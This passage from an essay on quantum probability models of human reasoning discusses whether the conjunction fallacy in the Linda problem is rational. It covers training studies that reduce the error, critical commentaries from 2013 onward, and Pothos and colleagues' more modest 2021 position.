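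To avoid the losing bet, a person only has to notice that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and never price a bet on "feminist bank teller" above a bet on "bank teller". This does not require considering 64 combinations, or even four.

Saving effort may still explain why the error comes naturally. To show that the shortcut is rational for a limited mind, someone would have to compare its accuracy with that of classical shortcuts that take equally little effort. The Bayesian sampler has a justification of this kind, since its estimates are incoherent but more accurate when samples are small. Busemeyer and colleagues leave it as an empirical question whether quantum or Bayesian methods work better for complex sequences of events whose joint probabilities are mostly unknown.

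### What people learn from training and tables

If people treat questions as incompatible because they know too little about the combinations, teaching them about the combinations should help, and it does. In Nilsson's 2008 study, people who practised judging conjunctions directly, with feedback, made fewer errors. The 2011 paper says the errors disappeared, but the 2017 paper reports only a reduction. Wolfe and Reyna taught people to work out joint probabilities with two-by-two tables, which also reduced errors. Busemeyer and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which training weakened order effects when people inferred causes from evidence.

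These results fit the idea that people switch to a single set of possibilities once they know enough to build one. But in a 1989 study by Agnoli and Krantz, a brief lesson in the algebra of sets also reduced conjunction errors. Since the lesson gave no information about how many feminists work in banks, at least some people already knew enough to avoid the error and needed only a reminder of how the two groups are related. Pothos and colleagues suggest that the lesson encourages people to treat the questions as compatible. That description may be right, but the lesson's success weakens the excuse that people could not form a compatible representation.

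They also cite evidence that people who score well on a test of reflective thinking are more likely to treat questions as compatible. The error then looks like a first impression that more thought can correct, much as Savage corrected his own Allais choice. The impression often remains after someone has understood the rule, as an optical illusion can, but its persistence is no reason to believe it.

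### The commentaries of 2013 and the later replies

Several commentaries published with Pothos and Busemeyer's 2013 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* disputed its claims about rationality. In *Quantum probability, intuition, and human rationality*, Oaksford (2013) argued that quantum probability lacks an intuitive foundation. Classical logic and probability rest on the idea that it is bad to believe both a statement and its negation, and he wrote that quantum logic denies this idea.

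The 2011 model avoids the simplest form of that charge, because it gives "A and not A" a probability of exactly 0. But it allows something close to a contradiction over a series of questions. In the two-dimensional example, someone who has called Linda a feminist has a 48% chance of denying it after answering the question about her job.

Pothos and Busemeyer compared their position with an earlier change in psychology. Many researchers gave up classical logic as the standard for everyday reasoning, because new evidence can overturn everyday conclusions, and adopted classical probability instead. In this comparison, accepting quantum probability would be the next step. However, the move to classical probability kept the principle that a conclusion is at least as probable as any statement that guarantees it. "Linda is a feminist bank teller" guarantees "Linda is a bank teller", so the conjunction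 error of judging the first more probable breaks that principle.

Grace and Kemp (2013) argued that evolution would favour animals that follow classical probability in decisions they face repeatedly, because those choices bring the most reward in the long run. One of their examples is probability matching, which means choosing each option as often as it is rewarded. Suppose food is behind the left door 70% of the time and behind the right door 30%. An animal that always chooses left finds the food 70% of the time, while one that matches probabilities finds it only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Grace and Kemp note that other animals choose optimally in such tasks but humans do not. Their objection is weaker for unfamiliar, one-off judgements like the one about Linda, where Pothos and Busemeyer most expect quantum reasoning.

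Houston and Wiesner (2013), in *Is quantum probability rational?*, thought it premature to call quantum probability the best practical scheme for decisions. *A quantum of truth?*, another commentary, objects that the theory can be as arbitrary as the models Pothos and Busemeyer criticise. This is a serious problem for a standard of rationality, because researchers could excuse almost any error by declaring the two questions involved incompatible. The 2021 paper concedes that incompatibility "can be hard to justify independently".

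The sure-loss proof of 2017 answered part of this criticism by giving quantum probability the same kind of foundation as classical probability. *What are the appropriate axioms of rationality for reasoning under uncertainty*, a 2020 commentary in the same journal, returned to the problem of limited resources. It objects that the Bayesian reasoning used in the article it responds to quickly becomes intractable, and it proposes the quantum axioms as a simpler and more comprehensive alternative. But it also argues that defining rationality by axioms misses a key issue, because people facing vague information have to define rationality themselves. If so, the quantum axioms cannot settle what is rational either.

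By 2021, Pothos and colleagues were making a more modest claim. They wrote that "the heart of rationality is still classical probability theory", but that it applies separately within each set of compatible questions. On this view, a person's judgements must be coherent within each set but not across sets. Linda's politics and her job belong in the same set, because both are settled facts about her.
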